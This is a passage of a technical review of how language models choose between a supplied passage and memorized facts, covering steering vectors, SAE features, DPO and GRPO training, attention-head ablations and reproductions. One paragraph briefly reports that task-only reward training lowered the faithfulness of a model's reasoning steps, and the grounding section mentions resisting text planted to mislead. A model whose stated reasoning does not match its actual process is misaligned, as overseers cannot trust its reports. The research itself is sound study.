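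One feature in layer 8 of a Gemma 2 model was active on the word "primary" but had an output score near zero. Steering with it at high strength made the model repeat "school". Steering with a feature in layer 22 that had an output score of 0.81 produced a coherent sentence about a girl's hair.

The AxBench scores for Gemma-2-9B were:

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |
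| LoRA (light fine-tuning) | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Difference in means | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE, original result | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, repeated by Arad and colleagues | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement by comparing their filtered result with the original one, but the gain over their own unfiltered scores is 86 per cent at layer 20 and 21 per cent at layer 31. The filter also drops every concept whose feature scores too low, whereas the other methods' averages cover all concepts.

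Later work supports the distinction but does not show that SAEs clearly outperform other methods. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) matched features to the topic tags on Stack Exchange posts and filtered them by output score. Steering with these features came close to LoRA, but prompting still did better. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports that a label based on the texts that most activate a feature may not describe the effect of steering with it.

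### Finding features that select a source

SpARE avoids part of this problem because it ranks features by the model's answers rather than by labels. But mutual information still only measures correlation, so a feature can predict whether the model will answer from the text or from memory without affecting that choice.

The output score isn't enough on its own to choose features for steering. A feature that makes the model follow the context should promote London in one prompt and a different word in the next, so it may have no fixed set of tokens to promote. Arad and colleagues found low input and output scores in middle layers, which is also where SpARE's edits work best. Filtering by output score could therefore discard the features that make the model follow the context. A better test is to steer each candidate on conflict prompts and count the answers that change, as Zhang and colleagues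 do.

Features that mark a familiar name could easily be mistaken for memory features. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) reports SAE features that are active on names a model can recall facts about, such as LeBron James, and others that are active on unfamiliar names. Strengthening the unfamiliar-name feature made Gemma 2 refuse questions about a well-known player, while strengthening the familiar-name feature made it invent facts about a fictional one. The unfamiliar-name feature also reduced the attention of heads that normally retrieve facts about the subject. Models answer from memory more often when the subject is common in their training data, so SpARE's ranking could favour features that mark a familiar name. The prompts in these experiments didn't include a passage, so the results don't show whether these features also affect the choice between a passage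 and memory.

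## Comparing the same model before and after training

Steering leaves a model's weights unchanged, but developers more often change them by training the model on examples in which it should answer from the passage. This training might build new components for using context or strengthen existing ones. If it mostly strengthens existing ones, the heads and steering vectors that researchers find in one version of a model should still work in the next.

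### Three kinds of training

Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of example answers. For conflicts, the examples pair a false passage with the answer it supports. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. In Context-DPO, Bi and colleagues built such pairs from ConFiQA. For the question about Bobby Moore, the preferred answer follows the false passage to Željko Komšić and the rejected one follows the real facts to Charles III. Let $r_w$ be the factor by which training has multiplied the probability of the preferred answer, compared with the original model, and $r_l$ the same factor for the rejected answer. The loss is

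$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{r_w}{r_l}\right)$$

Suppose training has doubled the probability of the Komšić answer and halved that of the Charles III answer. With $\beta = 0.5$, the loss falls from about 0.69 to 0.41.

After Context-DPO training, Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered 69.7 per cent of single-fact ConFiQA questions from the context, up from 35.8 per cent. Supervised training on the preferred answers raised the share to only 36.9 per cent. But supervised training did much better in *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness* (Si, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), where the same model gave exactly the context answer to 49.2 per cent of ConFiQA questions before training, 65.1 per cent after supervised training and 66.3 per cent after Context-DPO. Both methods lowered its accuracy on FaithEval, from 52.0 per cent to 43.0 per cent after supervised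 training and 37.5 per cent after Context-DPO.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several answers to each question and a program scores them. Training then makes the answers that score above the group's average more probable and the others less probable. If all the answers in a group get the same score, the model learns nothing from that group.

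### Nine recipes from one starting model

In *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*, Gupta and Gupta (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct in nine ways. They tested each version on 1,089 CounterFact items that the starting model could answer from memory. They scored each version by the share of context answers among all context and memory answers, which equals one minus the memorization ratio.

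| Recipe | What the training rewards or imitates | Score, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 55.8 |
| GRPO, answer | Overlap with the correct answer | 56.9 |
| GRPO, evidence prompt | The same, with a prompt that stresses the evidence | 59.5 |
| GRPO, citations | Correct answers and correct citations | 56.3 |
| GRPO, context use | Correct answers that the passage makes more probable | 57.7 |
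| GRPO, conflicts | The answer in a false passage | 56.6 |
| Supervised, control | Answers to questions without conflicts | 58.3 |
| Supervised, KAFT mix | Answers with false, true and irrelevant passages | 60.2 |
| Supervised, conflicts | Answers to a set with 78 per cent conflicts | 62.0 |
| DPO | Preferred answers in ConFiQA pairs | 64.6 |

Over four runs with different random seeds, the first GRPO recipe gained 0.6 points on average and the second gained 1.7. Supervised training on conflicts gained 6.3 points, 4.4 more than the control, and DPO gained 9.2. The first GRPO recipe did improve what it rewarded, since F1 on HotpotQA rose from 44.2 to 56.3.

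DPO had a much larger effect on ConFiQA, where it raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's score from 58.6 to 96.4 per cent. Scores for four other models, with 3 to 7 billion parameters, rose from between 36.2 and 58.6 per cent to between 94.2 and 98.0 per cent. But the training pairs also came from ConFiQA. On FaithEval, DPO raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's score only from 68.4 to 71.6 per cent, close to the 70.5 per cent it reached with supervised training on conflicts.

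The score also leaves out answers that match neither source. Gupta and Gupta counted all the answers to 137 ConFiQA questions whose facts the starting model knew, and the share that gave only the context answer rose from 46.7 to 75.9 per cent after training. The recipes also differ in their data, since DPO used 4,500 pairs and supervised training used 1,500 examples, so the table isn't a ranking of the training methods themselves.

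### Why GRPO did little, and when it does more

Four of the GRPO recipes used HotpotQA passages that contain the correct answer. When memory and passage agree, a reward for correct answers doesn't favour either source. This can't explain why the fifth recipe, which rewarded the answer in the false passage, gained only 0.8 points in a single run.

Gupta and Gupta tested whether the model produced the context answer too rarely to learn from it. On 61.3 per cent of the training questions, the answers in a group had no usable difference in reward. The researchers gave the model a short supervised warm start on 200 examples, which raised the share of questions with at least one context answer in eight attempts from 38.0 to 45.3 per cent. The same GRPO training then added only 0.1 points. But about 62 per cent of groups still had no usable difference in reward, so the warm start did not remove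 the suspected cause.

One experiment supports the idea that rare successes can block learning. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) trained small models on games in which a key usually opens a chest, but the player should try another tool after repeated failures. GRPO made the models switch tools at better moments when switching was common enough in the original training data, but made switching even less frequent when it was rare in that data.

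A run had about even odds of learning to switch if it was expected to produce 35 groups in which at least one attempt switched and won. No run learned one particular switch with the original amount of training, but 15 of 20 learned it with four or eight times as much. These models had about 10 million parameters and learned from failed actions, not documents. Still, the result suggests that a short GRPO run can fail where a longer one would succeed.

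Rewarding a model directly for using evidence can also help. In *LongRLVR*, Chen, Shieh and Bing (2026) explain why a reward for the final answer teaches a model little about selecting evidence. Suppose a question needs four passages and the model selects each one independently 30 per cent of the time. Selecting one leads to a full answer only if the model also selects the other three, which happens in $0.3^3$, or 2.7 per cent, of attempts. Chen and colleagues therefore added a reward for naming the right passages, which raised a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on RULER-QA, a test of questions about long texts, from 73.2 to 88.9.

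*EvidenceRL* (Tamo, Lu et al., 2026) trained models to diagnose heart conditions from patient records. A separate model scored how well the record supported their reasoning, from −1 for contradiction to 1 for support. Llama-3.2-3B's average score was 0.45 before training, 0.56 after reinforcement learning (GRPO) that rewarded correct diagnoses, and 0.77 when the reward also included the support score. When a different model scored support, the share of diagnoses that were both correct and supported rose by 1 to 16 percentage points across five models, so part of the gain may be specific to the scoring model used in training.

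Rewarding a model only for task performance can reduce its faithfulness. In *GRACE*, this training improved a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model's answers but lowered the faithfulness of its reasoning steps from 67.7 to 63.6. Adding a reward for faithful steps improved both.

Si and colleagues ran the closest test to a context-memory conflict, with 10,000 synthetic training questions that include some with false passages. They report that GRPO with rewards for both short and long answers raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's overall score on 11 tasks by 22.6 per cent. The small gains in the nine-recipe comparison therefore don't show that GRPO fails to improve context use in general, and Gupta and Gupta limit their conclusion to their own rewards and starting models.

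### The same heads after training

Gupta and Gupta looked for the heads behind these gains by removing one head at a time from each trained model and listing the eight whose removal mattered most on conflict prompts. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, which has 336 heads, the trained versions they examined shared seven or eight of these with the starting model. In the 3-billion-parameter model, every version shared all eight.

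A list of generally important heads might also stay the same, so the search was repeated on a matched task that required recall from memory. It found none of the eight conflict heads. Removing those eight reversed the preferred answer in 84.3 per cent of conflict prompts but in only 0.8 per cent of recall prompts. The roles were less separate in the other direction, because removing the recall heads weakened the model's preference on conflict prompts about a quarter as much as on recall prompts.

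The overlap shows that DPO didn't move the task to different heads. But it was just as high for GRPO and the supervised control, which barely changed the model's answers, so it doesn't show that changes in these heads produced DPO's gain.

### Adding and subtracting the starting direction

Interventions on the residual stream give more direct evidence about the gain. Before training, the researchers built a difference-in-means vector from prompts that the model answered from context and prompts that it answered from memory. At layer 21 of 28, this vector had a cosine similarity of 0.915 to 0.984 with the vectors they later built from four trained versions of the model.

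The score for the nine recipes leaves out answers that match neither source, so, like the memorization ratio, it can hide a loss of context answers after an edit to this direction. Gupta and Gupta therefore fix the list of questions before the intervention and divide by all of them. They count an answer only if it contains the context answer and not the memorized one. In one of their tests, this fixed denominator changed the measured effect of subtraction from 4.0 to 16.2 points.

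The table shows this measure on ConFiQA, in per cent, with random vectors of the same length as a control:

| Model | Edit | Starting direction | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B, starting model | Add | 56.9 | 46.0 |
| Qwen 1.5B, supervised on conflicts | Subtract | 26.7 | 67.2 |
| Qwen 1.5B, DPO | Subtract | 42.5 | 70.1 |
| Qwen 3B, DPO | Subtract | 49.3 | 65.5 |
| Qwen 7B, DPO | Subtract | 52.6 | 70.1 |
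| Llama 3B, DPO | Subtract | 59.5 | 79.2 |

Subtracting the vector left both trained 1.5-billion-parameter models below the starting model's unsteered score of 46.7 per cent, although the sets of questions differed slightly. The subtraction therefore removed more than training had added. The trained models still depend on the vector's direction to follow the context, but the experiment doesn't isolate the part of that ability that training added. Subtracting the same vector from the starting model would show how much of the drop is unrelated to training.

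These edits are also large, since a strength of 50 is about half the average length of Qwen's residual stream. Llama's residual stream is about a quarter as long as Qwen's. Strengths on Qwen's scale severely damaged Llama's generated text, so the researchers reduced the strength to 13. Even in the DPO version of Qwen 1.5B, 41 per cent of outputs did not clearly follow either source after the subtraction, compared with 27 per cent for the random vector.

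Adding the direction did less damage. At a strength of 20, the starting model rose from 46.7 to 56.9 per cent, closing 35 per cent of the gap to DPO's 75.9. No question got worse, and recall without a passage barely changed. A strength of 30 closed 40 per cent of the gap but altered the model's predictions more than the researchers' limit allowed. With no steering, the starting model reached 55.5 per cent when the passage was presented as Bob's opinion. It could therefore already follow the context more often than it did, but the direction leaves most of DPO's gain unexplained.

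During DPO, the score on ConFiQA rose from 57.7 to 93.2 per cent in the first fifth of training and ended at 96.1. Over the whole run, the direction stayed within about 15 degrees of where it started. This is consistent with training strengthening a signal the model already had. However, the angle doesn't measure the signal's strength, and other directions may have changed.

Gupta and Gupta built a second vector from prompts with and without a passage, as Anand and colleagues had done for ContextFocus. It was nearly perpendicular to the first. Steering with one vector while removing the other from the residual stream still had a significant effect in three of four tests. The presence of a passage and the choice to answer from it therefore seem to have largely separate effects in these models.

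### From base model to instruction-tuned model

All these experiments started from instruction-tuned models, so the mechanism that DPO reused could have developed during instruction tuning. *Rewired or Gated?* compares base models with their instruction-tuned versions. It distinguishes rewiring, in which different heads become important, from gating, in which the same heads remain important but their influence changes.

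The researchers used 764 ParaConflict prompts for Llama and Qwen and 870 for Gemma, most of them about athletes' sports. The table gives the percentage of answers that followed the false context:

| Model | Terse, base | Terse, tuned | Coherent, base | Coherent, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 67.5 | 26.3 | 98.3 | 95.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 64.5 | 22.0 | 100.0 | 87.8 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 87.0 | 36.9 | 99.7 | 99.2 |

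The instruction-tuned models were much less likely than the base models to repeat a terse false statement, but they followed a coherent false passage almost as often. The test gave both versions plain text without the chat format that tuned models normally receive, so the rates may differ in a chat system. Fouilhé and colleagues found that further training had no consistent effect across 31 models.

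The mix of examples in the training data may partly explain the shift towards memory. *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (2024) found that few examples in three instruction datasets depend on earlier text in the conversation. According to *Beyond Black-Box Interventions*, Sachin Goyal and colleagues found that training a model on answers it already knows makes it rely more on memory.

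Training also changes which passages a model follows. Wangsajaya, Yu and Augenstein (2026), in *Emergence of Context Characteristics Sensitivity in Large Language Models*, tracked this change in four Llama and OLMo models. During supervised training, the models came to favour passages that are fluent, short and similar in wording to the question. DPO weakened or strengthened these preferences, depending on how the preferred and rejected examples differed. A preference for fluent text is consistent with the results for coherent passages. But these preferences can't explain why tuned models reject the terse statements, which are short and repeat the wording of the question.

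### Overlap, roles and ablation

*Rewired or Gated?* identified the important heads by estimating how much a small change in each head's output would move the model between the two answers. The paper then compared the top heads in the base and tuned versions by Jaccard similarity. Two lists of ten that share nine heads score 9/11, or 0.82, and two that share eight score 8/12, or 0.67. The average was 0.74 for Llama, 0.60 for Qwen and 0.82 for Gemma, far above chance. The paper had set the threshold for high similarity at above 0.6 in advance, so Qwen is a borderline case.

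The connections between components changed more. Of the 50 most important connections, the two versions shared 38 in Llama, 35 in Gemma and 28 in Qwen. The paper's rule uses only the overlap of heads to distinguish gating from rewiring, so all three families count as gating, though part of Qwen's circuit may still have been rewired.

The researchers also checked whether heads kept their roles. Li and colleagues had found that one head can contribute to both sources, which they called superposition. The superposition index measures the balance between a head's pull towards the context answer, $c$, and its pull towards the memorized one, $m$:

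$$S = \frac{c - m}{|c| + |m|}$$

A hypothetical head that adds 0.9 to London's score and 0.3 to Warsaw's has an index of 0.6/1.2 = 0.5, so it mainly supports the answer in the context. If tuning changes these contributions to 0.3 and 0.9, the index becomes −0.5 and the head now mainly supports the memorized answer. If tuning instead halves both original contributions, the index stays at 0.5.

Only two or three heads per family switched roles, and the average index moved by less than 0.05. Such small shifts don't account for a fall of more than 40 points in context answers. However, the index can't detect gating, which is a change in a head's overall strength.

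In the causal test, the researchers amplified the outputs of the top context heads, replaced them with averages, or set them to zero, and did the same for the top memory heads. Context answers moved in the predicted direction in all 36 combinations of six models and six interventions. The paper gives the probability of this happening by chance as $2^{-36}$. That figure assumes 36 independent tests, but several interventions act on the same heads.

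Averaging out five context heads lowered context answers by 31 percentage points in base Llama and 10 in tuned Llama. The tuned model gave fewer context answers to begin with, so these are relative losses of about 46 and 38 per cent. In Gemma, the relative losses were 95 and 92 per cent. Removing random heads from the same layers had almost no effect on average. The top context heads therefore remained about as important after tuning, relative to how often the model followed the context.

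### How far the evidence for reuse goes

Together, the two studies support the view that models reuse the same attention heads after instruction tuning, at 3 to 4 billion parameters, and after later training on conflicts, at 1.5 to 7 billion. But the studies identified different sets of heads in the tuned version of Qwen-2.5-3B, which has 36 layers. The eight heads that Gupta and Gupta found by removal are all in layers 5 to 24, while the median layer of the top heads in *Rewired or Gated?* is 31. The studies used different methods and prompts, so each list may be stable across training and still miss heads that the other includes.

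*Rewired or Gated?* suggests that pruning methods such as PH3 should transfer from base models to tuned ones, but overlap between their head lists doesn't guarantee that the same settings will work. In Llama, subtracting the starting direction at layer 15 lowered context answers by 19.6 points compared with subtracting a random vector. At layer 21, the layer used in the smallest Qwen, the difference was 1.8 points. A developer would still have to retest the layer and strength after each round of training.

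## Reproductions on other models, prompts and facts

An edit may also need retesting when the wording or the kind of fact changes, because most of the original experiments used one template and one dataset. *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published three reproductions of Ortu and colleagues' CounterFact experiments. *Reproducibility Study of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (Wiegman, Perotti and colleagues, 2025) repeated them on GPT-2. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-2 small and Pythia-6.9B and added Llama-3.1-8B. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (Campregher, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested competing explanations of the same attention heads in GPT-2 small and Pythia-6.9B.

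All three studies confirm that a few attention heads strongly influence whether the model gives the true or the false answer. In the GPT-2 results of Dotsinski and colleagues, single attention layers pushed the model towards the false answer by up to about 1.3 logits, and feed-forward layers did so by up to 0.7. The three studies share an author (Maria Heuss) and build on the original experiments, so they are not fully independent.

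### Answers hidden in the question

Ortu and colleagues reported that each model answered all its test items correctly without context. Dotsinski and colleagues found that Pythia ranked the true answer first on 9,137 of its 10,000 items, but GPT-2 small did so on only 5,179. The main findings about attention heads still held when they removed the items that the models had failed.

A second and more important flaw is that many subjects contain the answer, as in "Honda Aviator" or "Microsoft Office 2007", so a model can name the company by copying it from the subject. Campregher and colleagues found this in 62 per cent of the GPT-2 items and 29 per cent of the Pythia items. They then multiplied the two GPT-2 heads' attention to the false answer by ten. GPT-2 gave the true answer on 71 per cent of the items that contained it in the subject, so these items produced about five in six of the true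 answers. On the other items, 23 per cent of its answers were true and 45 per cent matched neither company. In Pythia, amplifying three heads raised the share of true answers on items without the answer in the subject only from about 30 to 40 per cent.

This also weakens part of the evidence about where the recalled fact appears. Ortu and colleagues found the true answer at the subject's position in early layers, but the logit lens may just have been picking up the word "Honda" there. On prompts about arts and entertainment, Dotsinski and colleagues found that neither answer was strongly present at that position.

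### Amplifying the heads when the prompt is true

Campregher and colleagues tested whether the heads suppress only falsehoods or any copied word by putting the true answer in the prompt, as in "iPhone was developed by Apple. iPhone was developed by". If the heads suppressed only falsehoods, amplifying them should not have changed the model's answer from "Apple".

The share of true answers fell steadily as the multiplier rose. In GPT-2 it dropped below 90 per cent at a multiplier of five and below 70 per cent at ten. Pythia's share also fell below 70 per cent at ten, and its other answers were mostly "the" or "also". This supports Callum McDougall and colleagues' explanation that the heads suppress copying in general. But general damage from such a large edit could have caused part of the drop. Amplifying random heads in GPT-2 changed little up to a multiplier of ten, but Campregher and colleagues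 ran that control on false statements.

Wiegman and colleagues instead concluded that the GPT-2 heads reduce the copying of false statements and increase the copying of true ones. Campregher and colleagues amplified only the heads' attention to the stated answer, so both results could still hold if the heads normally support a true answer by attending to other words. Wiegman and colleagues also found that amplifying several of these heads together, while weakening the heads that copy, increased factual accuracy further.

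Neither study settles the role of the memory head that Yu and colleagues found in Pythia-1.4b. Campregher and colleagues compared their results with that work but did not test Pythia-1.4b.

### Changing the sentence, the subject and the model

Campregher and colleagues also varied the repeated wording of the original prompts by rewriting one or both sentences, for example as "Consider iPhone. It was developed by Google." The table shows how often GPT-2 gave the true answer, in per cent:

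| Form of the false statement | Form of the sentence to complete | No change | Attention × 5 | Attention × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Plain | 4.1 | 50.3 | 52.7 |
| "Consider …" | Plain | 21.9 | 76.5 | 54.3 |
| "Many people know …" | Plain | 19.3 | 69.9 | 38.2 |
| "Consider …" | "Consider …" | 0.5 | 29.0 | 44.8 |
| "Many people know …" | "Many people know …" | 0.1 | 29.9 | 33.0 |

The heads had an effect in every form, but the best multiplier varied. Ten was best for plain repeated sentences. In the second row, ten gave 54 per cent true answers, compared with 77 per cent for five.

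Dotsinski and colleagues replaced the second sentence with a question ("What company developed iPhone? Answer:"). Of the unedited GPT-2's answers that matched either company, 49.8 per cent were true. The figure was 46.1 per cent when the two heads were amplified on the original wording, so rewording the prompt worked about as well, although the two sets of items differ.

Combining the question with the amplified heads gave 94.0 per cent, excluding the 1,403 of 4,329 answers that matched neither company. The edit removed 1,996 false answers and added only 593 true ones.

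With the heads amplified, true answers outnumbered false ones only in prompts about cars, computers and telecommunications. The car and computer prompts are also the ones that usually contain the company's name, so the difference may come from the leaked answers rather than the subject.

Campregher and colleagues found that the heads' contributions depend more on the type of answer, such as a place or a language, than on the type of subject. In Pythia, two heads supported the false answer for some types and the true answer for others. Their contributions averaged 0.00 and 0.03, so a search that averages over the whole dataset would miss them. The researchers suggest that heads specialize more in larger models, but GPT-2 and Pythia differ in other ways besides size.

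The method worked poorly on Llama-3.1-8B. Dotsinski and colleagues found one head that strongly favoured the false answer and several that weakly favoured the true one. Switching off the first head, or multiplying the attention of the two strongest heads favouring the true answer by five, raised the share of true answers only from 15 to 22 per cent. They could not tell whether more heads are involved in Llama or whether they had missed the right ones by using the logit lens. The second explanation is plausible, because JUICE worked well on terse conflicts in the closely related Llama-3-8B, using heads that Li and colleagues had chosen by testing their effects.

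### Size and familiarity across 31 models

Fouilhé and colleagues repeated Yu and colleagues' capitals test on 31 models from the Pythia, GPT-2, Qwen3 and Ministral-3 families and added the other five kinds of fact in ParaConflict.

Larger models gave more memorized answers for all six kinds of fact, with rank correlations between 0.43 and 0.81. Larger models also recalled more facts without context, which explains part of this trend. The correlation was weakest for capitals and languages, which even fairly small models had memorized.

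The trend is also uneven within families. Pythia-2.8b, the largest model that Yu and colleagues tested, preferred the prompt's false capital in 29 per cent of cases. The 6.9- and 12-billion-parameter versions did so in 54 and 51 per cent of cases, respectively.

Yu and colleagues found that models rely more on memory for countries that are common in the training data. Fouilhé and colleagues tested this in 31 models, using word frequencies in general text to estimate how familiar each country was. By their criterion, the effect held in 17 models. It disappeared in Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B. Fouilhé and colleagues suggest that models trained on far more text may store even rare facts firmly, or that their frequency estimates may not match the training data.

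Qwen3-14B may have shown no effect of familiarity simply because it rarely answered from memory. It gave a memorized answer in at most 2.4 per cent of cases at every level of familiarity, which leaves almost no room for a difference between levels. The base version of the same model is a better counterexample, because it answered from memory in 21 to 32 per cent of cases and still showed no effect.

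### Wording, repetition and filler

The low rate of memorized answers in Qwen3-14B depends on how the prompt is worded. Fouilhé and colleagues kept the false statement fixed and changed the words after it. With "Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:", the model never preferred the memorized capital. It preferred the memorized capital in 71 per cent of cases with "The capital of Poland is" and in 95 per cent with "Of course, the capital of Poland is". The abstract gives the largest effect of wording as 80 points, but the full results include this difference of 95 points.

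Changing the prompt's wording changed how often the models answered from memory by only 7 to 16 percentage points in the GPT-2 models, but by about 90 in the largest Pythia model and more than 90 in several Qwen3 models. The direction of the effect also varied. In the tests by Dotsinski and colleagues, phrasing the prompt as a question made GPT-2 more likely to give the true answer, while in Qwen3-14B the question produced more answers from the context than any other wording.

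Coherent false passages had a more consistent effect. They raised the share of context answers in all 31 models, by 1 to 57 points (median 19) compared with the terse statement. However, these passages state the false answer several times, and repetition alone has a large effect. Stating the terse claim twice raised the share to between 85 and 97 per cent in every Pythia model.

Fouilhé and colleagues also inserted a 128-token paragraph about plant cells between the false statement and the question. This raised context answers in Pythia-2.8b from 29 to 93 per cent. When the paragraph came before the statement instead, context answers were only 41 per cent, even though the false capital was then closer to the question. In other model families, the inserted paragraph often had the opposite effect, lowering context answers by 28 percentage points in Qwen3-4B and 39 in the base version of Ministral-3-3B.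 Lengthening a document could therefore change how often a model follows the context rather than its memory, even when the added text contains no evidence.

Models sometimes answer from the context with little understanding of it. When the prompt stated that the capital was *not* the false city, the smallest Pythia model still preferred that city in 97 per cent of cases. In the 12-billion-parameter model, the negation lowered the rate from 51 to 9 per cent.

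### Disagreement about further training

In *Rewired or Gated?*, instruction tuning made models from all three families (Llama, Qwen-2.5 and Gemma) much less likely to repeat a terse false statement. Fouilhé and colleagues found that further training shifted some models towards memory and others away from it. Averaged over six kinds of fact, it lowered the share of answers drawn from memory by 12.7 points in Qwen3 and by 5.0 in the reasoning versions of Ministral-3, but raised that share by 20.9 in the instruction-tuned versions of Ministral-3.

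Both studies gave the models plain text from ParaConflict. *Rewired or Gated?* used models with 3 to 4 billion parameters and mostly facts about athletes. Fouilhé and colleagues tested pairs of models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and weighted each kind of fact equally. The choice of facts doesn't explain the difference, because memory answers about athletes also fell in Qwen3, by an average of 11.8 points. Size may explain some of it, since memory answers about athletes rose by 1.1 points in Qwen3-4B and most of the average drop came from the two largest models.

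Training may also change how a model responds to a particular wording. On questions about capitals, tuning made Qwen3-14B answer from memory less often with the standard question, by 26 points, but the tuned model almost always answered from memory after "Of course". Fouilhé and colleagues stopped every answer after ten tokens, which gives models trained to reason at length little chance to do so.

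### Predicting the source from the task

Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, argues that studies disagree partly because they pose the conflict in different ways. The framework distinguishes three situations, or regimes, each with its own main influence on the answer:

- When the model sees only a document and a question, the quality of the document matters most.
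- When the model has already given its own answer, what matters most is how firmly it has memorized the fact.
- When the prompt names the source to use, that instruction matters most.

Jeripity Venkata tested this on 450 questions from PopQA, a dataset that covers both famous and obscure subjects, and used 100 of them to test the instructions. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each of five models followed a single false sentence that contradicted the correct answer. Well-known subjects are the third with the most Wikipedia page views, and obscure subjects are the third with the fewest.

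| Model | False sentence and question | After its own answer, obscure subjects | After its own answer, well-known subjects | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1 | 95.3 | 71.7 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4 | 94.6 | 71.0 | 6.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6 | 96.0 | 94.5 | 11.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7 | 84.6 | 53.8 | 50.6 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0 | 64.4 | 43.4 | 70.8 |

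When told to use only the document, all five models followed the false sentence every time. The instruction had a very large effect in most models, but Llama and DeepSeek still followed the document in half or more of their answers when told to ignore it.

Familiarity mattered again after a model had given its own answer. In a logistic regression, each roughly 2.7-fold rise in page views lowered the odds of following the false sentence by 31 to 40 per cent. The effect in Gemini was no longer significant when the analysis included answers that matched neither source. Claude and GPT-5.5 nearly always followed the false sentence when it stood alone, so familiarity made almost no difference there. This could also explain why Qwen3-14B showed no frequency effect.

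The test only partly supports the framework. It did not vary the quality of the document, so the claim about the first situation rests on earlier studies. Even in that situation, where the framework predicts little difference, Llama resisted the false sentence more often for well-known subjects. Telling GPT-5.5 in a single message what it had previously answered barely changed its behaviour, and Jeripity Venkata suggests that such prompts may belong to the first situation. But the framework is harder to refute if prompts are assigned to a situation after the results are known.

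The experiment with earlier answers changed both the structure of the conversation and its content, because the second message added that a new source disagreed. Without a document, the models answered only 40 to 62 per cent of the questions correctly. Some of the effect of familiarity may therefore come from whether a model knows a fact at all, and the main regression did not control for this.

### Heads and directions tied to a template

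These results make it harder to find a head or direction that selects the source. Building a steering vector for Qwen3-14B from context answers and memory answers requires enough of both, but the standard question yields almost no memory answers and "Of course" yields few context answers. Combining the two wordings would supply enough of each, but the two groups would then differ in wording as well as source, and the vector would include both differences. A probe trained on the same groups could succeed by detecting "Of course" instead of the source.

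Selecting components on several templates reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. The heads that Li and colleagues chose using several types of conflict still worked less well on paraphrased prompts, and the vector that Lou and colleagues built from NQ-Swap barely increased how often Llama answered from the context on CounterFact.

A stricter test would balance the wordings within each group, use some templates to choose the head or direction and its strength, and measure the effect on a template and a kind of fact not used in that choice. It should also include true statements, as Campregher and colleagues did.

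## Side effects, and whether internal control makes grounding dependable

A head or steering vector that works across templates and kinds of fact may still make a model less reliable in other ways. Grounding means that a model bases its answers on supplied documents. To be dependable, it has to meet five requirements:

- The model uses relevant text, even when the text contradicts a memorized fact.
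- It resists irrelevant text and text that someone has planted to mislead it.
- It still answers correctly from memory when the prompt contains no document.
- It keeps its general abilities, such as writing fluently and solving maths problems.
- The developer knows how often it will fail on new inputs.

Most studies of context-memory conflict measure how well a model uses relevant text, and some check its general abilities. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (Goyal and Daumé, 2026) reviewed 12 steering methods and benchmarks. Eight measured fluency or benchmark performance, and two looked at behaviour closely related to the target. None checked whether that related behaviour survives unusual or hostile inputs.

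### Steering for faithfulness with a distracting passage

Goyal and Daumé steered four instruction-tuned models, with 2 to 8 billion parameters, to follow NQ-Swap passages that contradict what the models memorized. They compared five methods. The first used a difference-in-means vector, and the second used the weights of a linear probe. They trained the third, a supervised steering vector, to make the passage's answer more probable. The fourth, ReFT-r1, combined this training with a probe. The fifth, partial orthogonalization, takes a target direction, removes the part it shares with a direction for behaviour worth keeping, and deletes the result from the activations.

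The researchers used 256 training examples. Positive examples paired a question and an altered passage with the passage's answer, while negative examples paired the same prompt with the memorized answer. To protect recall, they added positive examples that had no passage and gave the original answer.

They then tested questions with an updated passage, a distracting passage, or no passage. For example, one question asks who won the NCAA basketball championship in 1994. The original answer is the Arkansas Razorbacks, but the updated passage names the Duke Blue Devils. The distracting passage states that the Kentucky Wildcats won in 1996, which is on the same topic but doesn't answer the question.

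The first pair of columns in the table shows the percentage of answers that exactly match the updated passage. The other two pairs show the percentage that exactly match the original answer. The ranges cover all five methods.

| Model | Updated, unsteered | Updated, steered | No passage, unsteered | No passage, steered | Distractor, unsteered | Distractor, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35 | 52–57 | 49 | 43–52 | 46 | 21–25 |
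| Qwen-2.5-7B | 55 | 76–82 | 42 | 39–47 | 25 | 1–8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 52 | 60–67 | 32 | 25–32 | 22 | 4–8 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 55 | 63–69 | 18 | 14–20 | 14 | 1–4 |

Every method made every model better at following the updated passage, and most changes were small when there was no passage. With a distractor, every method cut accuracy by roughly half or more, and the three smaller models gave few correct answers. Partial orthogonalization and the extra examples for recall did not prevent this drop.

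Steering mostly preserved general ability. Scores on MMLU and GSM8K fell by at most 5 points, except with the supervised vector, which lowered Llama-3.1-8B's scores by 27 points on MMLU and 17 on GSM8K. ReFT-r1 also made Qwen's text much less fluent. Gemma scored zero on GSM8K even without steering, mainly because its answers did not follow the required format, so that test could not detect a loss.

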